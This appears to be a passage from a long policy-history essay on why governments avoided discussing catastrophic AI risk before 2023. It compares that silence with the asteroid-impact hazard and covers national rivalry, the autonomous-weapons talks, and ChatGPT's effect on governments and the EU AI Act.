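How Johnson raised the subject reveals more than the reaction to it. A joke lets a leader mention extinction without having to defend the idea, but it makes it harder for the next speaker to discuss it seriously. Two years later, without an audience of foreign delegates, the same government wrote soberly about non-aligned AGI in its national strategy.

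After the Bletchley summit in 2023, the writer Calum Chace said that "the taboo is broken" and that no country's leader had raised the existential risk from AI before the previous month. This is a little too strong, since Obama had discussed the approach of general AI in a 2016 interview, and Johnson had at least joked about it. But Chace was right that leaders had hardly ever treated the risk seriously in public.

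No diplomat is known to have said publicly that fear of ridicule kept them quiet about AI. People rarely admit to such a fear, so the lack of admissions is only weak evidence against this explanation. But the evidence for it is limited to a few remarks and what is generally known about how officials behave.

### How silence can hide concern

Fear of ridicule can keep a group quiet even if everyone in it is worried. Sociologists study such situations with threshold models, in which people act only once enough others have.

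Suppose ten delegations all want to discuss loss of control, but each will speak only after a certain number of others have spoken. Their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody speaks, because every delegation is waiting for at least one other.

If one of the two delegations with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of zero instead, it would speak without waiting for anyone. The other delegation with a threshold of 1 would follow, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten had spoken. The average threshold would fall only from 4.6 to 4.5, but the number of speakers would rise from none to ten.

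The chain can also stop early. If the delegation with a threshold of 2 had needed three others to speak first, only two delegations would have spoken. Speaking first is therefore risky. Japan came close to taking that risk at the G7 in 2016, but no other government is known to have followed.

Public opinion can change quickly. Seth Herd, commenting on Noosphere89's post, recalled that staying at home to avoid COVID went from sounding crazy to being the consensus in about two weeks. But people were also learning during those weeks how dangerous the virus was, so they weren't just copying each other.

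The model shows that silence is poor evidence of indifference, but it doesn't show that diplomats were secretly worried about AI. Ten delegations that considered the idea nonsense would have been just as quiet. Telling hidden worry from disbelief would require asking delegates in private, which nobody appears to have done before 2023. The national documents of 2021 and 2022 suggest that some governments were more concerned than the joint texts indicate. But this difference would have arisen even if nobody feared ridicule, because it is hard to get many states to accept a contested sentence.

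### Asteroids as a laughing matter

People laughed at the danger from asteroids too, and governments eventually acted on it. No asteroid a few kilometres wide has hit Earth in recorded history, but one could fill the upper atmosphere with dust, ruin harvests around the world and kill a billion people or more.

The fullest account of the early years is *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998), written by an astronomer who took part in many of the events. Chapman writes that hardly anyone outside a small group of scientists knew of the danger before 1989. Other scientists could be dismissive. When he and his colleague David Morrison offered a paper on the present-day hazard to a 1988 conference on mass extinctions, the organisers first rejected it and then allowed them a poster.

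Politicians who took an interest in asteroids could be ridiculed. After Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about them in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and comedians made fun of him. According to Chapman, Quayle was said to be angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. Time quoted the journalist Leon Jaroff as saying that the scientists who started looking for asteroids in the 1970s "were greeted in Congress by giggles". In a 1994 text reproduced by the blog Cosmic Tusk, Lori Garver, later NASA's deputy administrator, and her co-authors wrote that anyone trying to persuade governments to spend serious money on the hazard had to overcome the "giggle factor".

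Ridicule didn't cause every delay. NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts in 1981, and the participants drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected that NASA had suppressed it because it discussed using nuclear explosives in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, had mainly been too busy to finish it.

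### The Spaceguard survey and the comet

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the main professional society for aerospace engineers, helped make the subject respectable. It drafted a paper calling for a better search and lobbied Congress. In September 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them. The committee accepted that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but thought the consequences made it "only prudent" to assess the threat.

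Morrison chaired the study on finding asteroids, known as the Spaceguard survey. In 1992 his group proposed six telescopes, which would cost about $50 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, the telescopes would find 90% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre that cross Earth's orbit.

The study on deflection went badly. Its participants met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to practise deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb, and others discussed using antimatter. The organisers kept journalists out, and the journalists suspected that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" NASA printed very few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. Chapman blames this partly on the giggle factor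 and partly on the controversy over Teller. A senior NASA official also saw the search as competition for the basic research he preferred.

In July 1994, astronomers and the public watched the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter. The impacts left black marks as large as Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragments hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

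The comet made the danger believable but did not immediately lead to a search programme. Shoemaker's committee took about a year to design a cheaper search, costing about $60 million over ten years. By then the public had lost interest, and an important congressional staff member had left. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the search because money was tight, and Congress held no hearings.

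The search got going only after another scare. In March 1998 astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit Earth in 2028, but withdrew the warning a day later. Two films about impacts were due in cinemas that summer. At a hearing in May, members of Congress from both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger, and NASA took on the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. It reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast. Congress had extended the search in 2005 to asteroids as small as 140 metres wide, most of which were still undiscovered when the paper was written.

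### From Chelyabinsk to the UN

International organisations began discussing asteroids early but acted slowly. The UN held a conference on them in New York in 1995, according to UN News (2013). A year later the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called on governments to support the search. A UN space conference recommended better coordination in 1999, and the UN's committee on outer space set up an expert group, Action Team 14, in 2001. The OECD held a workshop in January 2003. In a paper for it, *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, Chapman (2003) wrote that a three-kilometre asteroid could send civilisation into "a new Dark Age". But in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, Morrison (2005) found that all this international discussion had led to "no concrete action".

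The UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe all considered asteroid impacts, a danger that could end civilisation, years before they worked on AI. This matters for understanding the silence on AI because it shows that the end of civilisation was not a forbidden topic in these organisations, even while people still laughed about asteroids.

The UN's expert group finished its work with *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013*, dated 17 December 2012. On 15 February 2013, while diplomats were meeting in Vienna to discuss the group's recommendations (*United Nations Reviewing Asteroid Impact Threat*), a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows across the city and injured more than a thousand people. The diplomats endorsed the recommendations, and the UN General Assembly then welcomed them "with satisfaction".

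The plan led to two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network advises on when to alert governments and how to help them respond. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan how they would carry out a mission against an approaching asteroid (UN Information Service). According to SpaceNews, the plan required no new UN money because it mostly coordinated telescopes that countries already had or were building.

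The Chelyabinsk explosion of 2013 helped people who already had a plan, much as Kingdon's model would predict. The UN's experts had finished their recommendations two months earlier. NASA's yearly spending on finding asteroids had also already risen from $4 million to $20 million, as the Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported the day after the explosion. Spending reached $40 million in 2014, but The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) attributes the growth to President Obama's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid rather than to any new fear of impacts. NASA's summary of *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) does mention the explosion as background to the agency's decision to take on planetary defence in 2016.

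Some ridicule also continued after the explosion. A week later, *The Economist*'s *Dealing with asteroid strikes* noted that deflecting asteroids had "an even greater giggle factor" than detecting them. Science News' *When an asteroid heads for Earth* described asteroid watchers who had felt for years like Chicken Little, the character who warns that the sky is falling. NASA did not test deflection until September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid.

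### What asteroid researchers had that AI researchers lacked

Officials seem to have found asteroids easier to discuss because there was a visible event, an agreed probability, a cheap task with a measurable result, and support from a respected professional body. In 2019, people who worried about AI had nothing comparable to any of these.

The comet hurt nobody, but its impact on another planet gave officials a real example of the dangerous event to cite. The nearest equivalent for AI in 2019 was AlphaGo's victory at Go, which showed that AI was improving but not that anyone could lose control of it. Officials could later try ChatGPT for themselves, but it too demonstrated ability rather than danger, so the parallel with the comet is only partial.

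Scientists estimated the probability of a large impact from physical evidence, by counting craters on the Moon and dating its surface with rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back. Morrison put each person's risk of dying in an impact at roughly one in a million per year, about the same as the risk of dying on one return flight. For example, if an impact killed half of humanity once every 500,000 years, each person's yearly risk would be a half divided by 500,000, or one in a million. Officials could compare this with familiar dangers. Chapman's 1998 statement to Congress, published by the Southwest Research Institute, included a table of the odds of dying from such things as tornadoes and fireworks.

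Astronomers can also determine whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth. In early 2025 the warning network issued its highest alert so far, for asteroid 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting Earth reached 1 in 33 (Hyman, 2025, *How we track near Earth asteroids*). Further observations ruled out an impact in 2032, and a report listed in NASA's *National Policy and Planning* drew lessons from the episode that May. No comparable observation can rule out a loss of control over AI. Expert estimates of that risk varied widely in 2019 and still did in 2023.

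The search for asteroids was a modest request, which Morrison estimated would cost about $3 million a year. An official could support it without believing that an asteroid was on its way, because the search would most likely show that none was. The closest equivalent for AI, tracking its progress, would also have been cheap, but nobody could define a goal comparable to finding 90% of the dangerous asteroids. By the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute. Testing advanced models gave officials a definite task, although a model that passes today's tests may still be dangerous.

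Professional support made a difference because politicians could say they were following the experts. Aerospace engineers lobbied Congress for the asteroid search, and the International Astronomical Union set up a working group on near-Earth objects in 1991. By contrast, the main American association of AI researchers told the White House in 2016 that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence. The scientists who signed the extinction statement in 2023 were eminent enough to serve much the same purpose as a professional body, though they were not one.

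By late 2023, AI had a version of everything that had helped asteroid risk overcome ridicule, except an agreed probability. Governments evidently did not need one to acknowledge the danger once respected people were talking about it. In the Bletchley declaration, as Chace quotes it, 28 governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without estimating its likelihood. An agreed estimate would probably have made the subject easier to raise earlier.

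### Limits of the comparison

Nobody makes money from asteroids approaching Earth, so no company would have lost business because NASA bought a telescope. A few companies hoped to mine asteroids, as Science News noted. Most people with a financial interest wanted governments to take the danger seriously, because astronomers needed telescopes, engineers needed projects, and weapons laboratories needed a new purpose. This made them look self-serving, but it also meant that someone was always lobbying for action.

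The companies building AI would lose money if its development slowed, and governments want the growth and military strength they expect from it. A minister who warned about asteroids in 2005 risked only ridicule in the press. One who warned about AI in 2019 also risked a dispute with the ministry promoting it, and that risk would have remained even if the ridicule had stopped.

The danger from asteroids also doesn't depend on what people decide to build. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can predict its path far ahead, whereas an assessment of AI goes out of date whenever a laboratory trains a better model.

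The asteroid case also suggests that the silence on AI risk was not unusually long. The UN endorsed a response to asteroids 32 years after NASA's workshop, while a summit on AI took place nine years after *Superintelligence*. If ridicule was a serious obstacle in both cases, AI risk overcame it much faster, despite opposition from powerful interests and the lack of an agreed probability.

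## National rivalry and the separate talks on autonomous weapons

Governments also had a more self-interested reason to avoid the subject of dangerous AI. Many saw AI as a source of economic growth and military strength, and feared falling behind. In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* calls the plan a considerable step towards China's goal of becoming a global technology superpower. Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that the order had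 a section on protecting the country's technological advantage. Canada, Japan, France and Germany also published national AI strategies in these years.

A government that wants to win such a contest has little to gain from discussing limits. Even officials who believed that AI might escape human control, and who didn't fear ridicule, could still keep quiet because raising the risk might lead someone to propose slowing AI down.

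In 2019 the United States was the only G7 member that would not support the Canadian and French plan for what became the Global Partnership on AI. White House officials said the partnership would duplicate the OECD's work and might lead to rules that held back innovation. The United States joined in May 2020, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, argued that democracies should work together on AI to counter China. The United States seems to have stayed out at first because it disliked regulation, then joined partly because of its rivalry with China.

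China's 2017 plan also fits this explanation poorly. In it, the State Council aimed for China to lead the world in AI, but also wanted to study shared international problems, including safety supervision and "robot alienation", a vague phrase that could cover machines turning against people.

### Securitisation and Nathan Sears's thesis

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears has made the best-developed argument that rivalry stops states from dealing with threats to all humanity. It builds on securitisation, the process by which leaders turn a subject into a security matter. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain, someone with authority tells an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something they value, usually the state, and that it justifies measures beyond normal politics. If the audience accepts this, the government can take steps that people would otherwise reject.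 The size of the danger matters less than one might expect. Air pollution kills far more people than terrorism, but governments pass emergency laws much more readily against terrorism.

Scholars use the word "macrosecuritisation" when the thing to protect is larger than a state, such as humanity. In his doctoral dissertation, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. According to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, he studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onwards.

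Sears concluded that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can act on humanity's behalf. Their leaders can describe a dangerous technology in two ways. If they say that it threatens everyone, it makes sense for rivals to hold back together. If they say that the nation will be in danger should a rival get the technology first, it makes sense to build it faster. Sears thought the choice depended on three things:

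- how stable the balance of power between states is;
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each description are, and what they want;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

When a technology is described mainly in terms of national rivalry, fear of the other country outweighs fear of the technology. Atomic energy is the classic example. After 1945, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

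Sears thought the great powers had failed to agree that AI called for extraordinary action, according to *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a CSER researcher. He also counted climate change, biodiversity loss, the abolition of nuclear weapons and international control of atomic energy as failures. In his view, the great powers had agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for such action. He counted only the United States, Russia and China as great powers because he thought only they had the means to destroy humanity.

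This classification is open to dispute. Belfield doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) wrote in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity had yet succeeded, although Sears had counted nuclear proliferation as a success. They found existing explanations unconvincing and looked instead at how people think about time, because a warning of extinction implies that humanity's time may run out. The evidence for Sears's theory is suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and no settled definition of success.

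Sears's theory explains the lack of a treaty on AGI much better than it explains why governments didn't mention the danger at all. Sears wanted to know why states don't take extraordinary action, and adding one sentence about loss of control to the OECD's principles would not have been extraordinary.

### What American officials were competing for

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later applied Sears's distinction to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations, labelling passages by theme and counting the labels. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in a report they date to 2019. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the labels in that report and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. Most of the scientists and technical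 organisations instead wrote about AI as a danger to humanity as a whole.

This fits Sears's account of two competing descriptions, but it is weak evidence about the years before 2023 because the sample was small and several of the texts came from 2023 and 2024. A national security commission is also likely to write about rivals. In American policy documents from 2016 to 2020, innovation was a much more common theme than competition with other countries.

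The two researchers also qualified Sears's conclusion, arguing that concern for national security can lead to cooperation. The United States, for example, gave up its biological weapons programme partly to stop such weapons spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the convention afterwards. To protect its own citizens, a government could similarly require AI companies to stop their models from helping to design pathogens, which would also benefit everyone else.

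A more basic problem with blaming rivalry for the silence about loss of control is that officials who thought superintelligence was science fiction had no reason to race towards it. They were competing over ordinary AI, for use in factories, surveillance and weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to attack a rival to prevent it, but also more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control. Even in October 2026, they found it far from clear that China was racing to build superintelligence. Before 2023, then, rivalry gave governments a reason to dislike limits on AI in general, but little reason to avoid discussing loss of control in particular.

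### The weapons talks from 2014 to 2022

One kind of dangerous AI, autonomous weapons, was on the intergovernmental agenda. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first meeting on these weapons in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014), their mandate was to discuss the questions raised by new technologies for such weapons, and it did not mention negotiations.

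The UN General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, but the convention requires consensus. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that rule was clearly important to the states that chose the convention as the forum. Countries with advanced weapons programmes could join the discussion knowing they could block any result they disliked.

Eighty-seven states attended the informal meeting of experts in 2014, 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called this turnout unusually high for such a meeting. In December 2016 the parties to the convention replaced these meetings with a formal group of government experts. The group was open to all parties, and other states, international bodies and campaign groups could also take part, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

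States mainly disagreed over whether the existing laws of war were enough. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that states negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred non-binding guidance. Russia complained that it was hard to discuss weapons that did not yet exist. China said it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that hardly any system would have counted.

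The parties agreed on some general points. One of the guiding principles of 2019 was that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons. In 2020 the group's chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, listed six points on which states agreed in their written contributions (SIPRI). One was that states needed to do more work on what kind of human involvement to require, and how much, so the central question was still unsettled after six years of meetings.

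In December 2021 most states in the group wanted to negotiate binding rules. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, a few states including Britain, the United States, India and Russia used the consensus rule to block progress. All four were already developing autonomous weapons. A review conference later that month could have opened treaty negotiations, but the parties agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022. By the end of that year they had no treaty, no mandate to negotiate one and no agreed definition of the weapons. They still had no definition when the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) wrote its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023).

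### Whether the weapons talks displaced the wider danger

The talks may have taken up much of the attention that diplomats could give to dangerous AI. Campaigners, scientists and a few sympathetic governments had limited time, and autonomous weapons gave them something specific to ask for. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute asked states to ban autonomous weapons. The talks also allowed other organisations to leave dangerous AI to someone else. The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence, and the European Commission left purely military systems out of its proposed AI Act. The group in Geneva could discuss only weapons. A civilian system that escaped its developers' control would have had no obvious place in any of these bodies, because it was not a weapon but was too dangerous to look like a question of ethics or product safety.

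Delegates to the weapons talks also used "human control" in a narrow sense. They mostly asked whether a soldier or commander should approve each attack, and had little reason to ask whether people could switch off a system more capable than humans.

However, the talks may also have made that discussion easier to start. They showed that states could formally discuss a future danger from AI before agreeing that the technology existed, and they gave diplomats years of practice in talking to engineers. According to a United Nations (2018) article, the informal meetings helped build consensus for the formal group, and outside organisations such as the Red Cross contributed by holding their own expert meetings. Officials could have taken the same steps for loss of control, starting with an informal meeting that required no commitments.

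Some of the same people worked on both subjects. Amandeep Gill, who had chaired the weapons talks, became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. His office organised the advisory body on AI that the UN set up in 2023.

Neither argument is very strong. Governments took up loss of control in 2023 while the weapons talks were still going on, which suggests the talks had not been holding back the wider subject. The case that they prepared the way for it rests mostly on a few people and a general similarity of method. Britain organised the Bletchley summit outside the UN and invited AI companies, which is not how the weapons talks had worked. The talks probably took up some campaigners' time and had only a small effect on whether governments discussed loss of control.

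### Rivals at Bletchley

Catastrophic AI risk reached the intergovernmental agenda when relations between the United States and China were at least as bad as before, which suggests that rivalry was not what had kept it off. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Both countries still signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

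This explanation also fits the earlier forums poorly. China did not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so American and Chinese delegates were not blocking each other's proposed wording there. Members could still have worried that limits on their own companies would help China, but a non-binding sentence about keeping AI under human control would not have imposed any limits.

National ambition may even have helped put catastrophic AI risk on the agenda in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and hosting the first summit was a way to claim that position. Less than two years earlier, Britain had helped to block rules on autonomous weapons, three months after writing about the danger of non-aligned AGI in its national strategy. British ministers apparently saw no conflict between discussing a distant danger and refusing limits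 on weapons Britain was developing.

### Why commitments are harder than statements

Rivalry is a much better explanation for the lack of binding commitments. A government loses almost nothing by signing a declaration that its rival ignores, but it can fall behind if it accepts a binding limit and its rival does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as falling behind its rival, and that a treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. The treaty is then worth signing only if the chance that the rival cheats and pulls ahead is below 20% (ten times two). An official who doubts the danger, and thinks the treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.2 points, would want the risk of cheating to be below 2%, which no inspector could guarantee for software. Doubt and rivalry therefore reinforce each other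 as obstacles to a treaty, though neither would stop a government from signing a declaration.

The Bletchley Declaration contained no binding limits. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This is close to what Sears would have predicted, because the commission responded to a powerful technology by wanting the country to get it first.

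The weapons talks have continued in much the same way. In November 2026 Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States weakened the text during the week, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so on the last morning it was changed to "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the ABC News article, an Associated Press report, describes the result similarly.

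The countries that want more freedom to build autonomous weapons have been able to prevent a treaty on them. Doubt and ridicule can't easily explain that outcome, because the parties have discussed these weapons since 2014, and activists say that drones able to strike targets on their own have already been used in a few conflicts.

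## Why ChatGPT moved governments when GPT-3 had not

Another explanation for the change in 2023 is capability surprise, meaning AI progress that arrives sooner or more visibly than officials and most experts expected. ChatGPT surprised almost everyone when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. But governments had hardly reacted when OpenAI released GPT-3, a closely related system, in June 2020. Comparing the two releases helps show what kind of surprise mattered.

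### What was new in each system

GPT-3 was a greater scientific advance than ChatGPT. It is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes it as ten times larger than any previous model of its kind. Earlier models needed thousands of examples to learn a task, but GPT-3 could attempt one from a description or a few examples.

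ChatGPT mainly made a model like GPT-3 easier to use. OpenAI (2022) built it from a GPT-3.5 model, an updated version of GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. The model learned to imitate sample conversations in which people had written both the user's and the assistant's parts. People also ranked alternative answers, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. OpenAI had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022 to little public notice.

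OpenAI's staff didn't think they had made a breakthrough. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. He still didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

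These interviews suggest that comparing ChatGPT with OpenAI's January 2022 model is a better test of why governments reacted than comparing it with GPT-3. OpenAI's models improved a good deal between 2020 and 2022, but apparently not much between January and November 2022, when the main changes were the dialogue format and free public access. Governments took no visible notice of the January model and reacted strongly to ChatGPT, so greater ability can't be the main reason for their reaction.

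### Who could try them

In March 2021, nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, that more than 300 applications relied on it, and that it produced 4.5 billion words a day. Many other people must have read some of those words, but often in search results or summaries of customer feedback, where they had no reason to think about AI. OpenAI kept a waiting list until 18 November 2021, and even then opened GPT-3 only to developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

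ChatGPT gained a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. Even if UBS's estimate was double the true number, ChatGPT had at least 500 times as many direct users after two months as GPT-3 had after nine months.

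| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2020 | 30 November 2022 |
| Main novelty | Size, and learning tasks from a few examples | Dialogue, and answers closer to what users want |
| Who could use it | Developers, with a waiting list until November 2021 | The general public, free of charge |
| Direct users | Tens of thousands after nine months | About 100 million a month after two months |
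| What else occupied governments | COVID-19 | War in Ukraine, food and energy crises |

GPT-3 did get press coverage. In September 2020 The Guardian published an opinion article that GPT-3 had generated, telling people not to be afraid of AI. AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* still described the article as famous the following spring. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) called it the world's best-known AI model for reading and writing. But a newspaper article is poor evidence of what a machine can do, because editors also shape the text. The Guardian's editors had assembled theirs from eight attempts, so a sceptical official could reasonably give them much of the credit.

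In 2021, an official who wanted to see what GPT-3 could do would have had to sign up as a developer and learn to write prompts. The original GPT-3 was built to continue a text, so a request for a speech on fisheries might produce a list of similar requests. With ChatGPT, the official could ask in ordinary language, get a passable draft in seconds and then ask for a shorter one. They could also choose a subject they knew well enough to judge the answer. Ulnicane, a researcher on technology policy, describes ChatGPT as a tool that everyone could play around with.

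With ChatGPT, officials' experience of AI changed much more than the technology's abilities did. Specialists had seen several years of steady improvement, but a minister who first tried a language model in December 2022 saw all of that progress at once.

### Whether governments were too busy in 2020

GPT-3 also came out at a bad time. At the UN's General Debate, where national leaders speak each September, the 2020 speeches were almost exclusively about COVID-19, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022).

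In September 2022, leaders from 91 countries and the EU raised digital subjects, almost twice as many countries as five years earlier. Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) noted that only a few of them mentioned AI. GPT-3 had by then been available to developers for more than two years. The Philippines wanted legal rules to prevent the use of AI as a weapon, and Rwanda saw a role for AI in peacebuilding and counter-terrorism.

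The pandemic may explain why governments missed GPT-3 in 2020, but not why they were still ignoring it in 2022. ChatGPT got their attention even though they were dealing with the war in Ukraine and its effects on food and energy in the winter of its release.

### Mentions in parliaments and at the UN

Legislative records show no clear jump after GPT-3. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mentions of AI and machine learning kept rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, but fell in Canada's.

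The increase after ChatGPT was much larger. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* searched legislative proceedings in 80 countries for the term "artificial intelligence" and found that mentions rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Britain had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the United States with 240. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, but only one became law.

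Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Stanford HAI found that mentions had risen almost tenfold since 2016, which implies average growth of roughly a third a year up to 2022. Had that continued, 2023 would have had about 1,660 mentions, so perhaps 500 of the 2,175 exceeded that trend. The totals also depend on the method. In a later edition covering 75 countries, Stanford HAI counted only 1,557 mentions for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024.

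The change was more abrupt at the UN. Three speakers raised AI in the 2017 General Debate, according to AP (2023). Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) found AI in 39 speeches at the September 2023 debate and attributed the rise mainly to ChatGPT. AP's figure was "more than 20", perhaps because it used a stricter test or counted before the debate had ended. Both figures are far above the handful of speeches that mentioned AI in 2022.

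These counts include every kind of remark about AI. Lesotho's prime minister was worried about privacy and Nepal's about misuse. Britain and Israel called for serious international action, while Malta was dismissive. AI also remained a small part of political debate, accounting for 1.06% of substantive speech in 33 parliaments in 2023 and 1.70% in 2026, according to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026).

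### General-purpose AI in the EU negotiations

Before ChatGPT, systems like GPT-3 did affect one important negotiation. EU governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI for the AI Act in 2021.

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its intended use, but a model like GPT-3 has no single use. If a start-up had built a CV-sorting tool on GPT-3, it would have had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, including those on data and testing. But OpenAI had trained the model, and the start-up could not inspect the training data. Lawmakers had to decide whether OpenAI should share the responsibility.

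At first, governments mostly spared the developers of general-purpose AI systems. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, shared a compromise text of the AI Act. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a new Article 52a left general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone used them in combination with high-risk applications. Eighteen governments had sent written comments before Slovenia drafted the text. The Council's progress report described the main change to the Act's scope as an explicit exclusion for national security.

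France took over as chair in January 2022 and wanted developers to do more. In May, the French Presidency of the Council of the EU (2022) proposed "proportionate and tailored" obligations for them, including when they released a system as open source. They would also have to cooperate with companies that built products on their systems. The stated purpose was "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Member states discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* (2022).

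Some of the pressure for such rules came from the risk community. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommended changes to the relevant articles and argued that the Act had to be prepared for very rapid progress. OpenAI lobbied for lighter obligations. According to a 2023 report in Time magazine, the company told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

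Even with the institute taking part, the governments' texts dealt with liability and product rules. The AI Act was meant to regulate products sold in the EU's single market, so negotiators asked which company should be responsible for a faulty one. Obligations on developers also made sense to people who had never thought about extinction, and the institute had little to gain by starting a dispute over extinction risk.

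It is hard to tell how much GPT-3 contributed to this debate. The Slovenian text's examples included speech recognition, translation and video generation, so governments were considering more than language models.

EU member states adopted a common position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to Open Future, its provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September. The Commission was to define developers' obligations later, and the draft law treated such models as a problem of shared responsibility between companies. The final Act of 2024 went much further. Its preamble lists possible risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including problems of control when a model is not aligned with human intent, and models that make copies of themselves.

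### Surprise among experts

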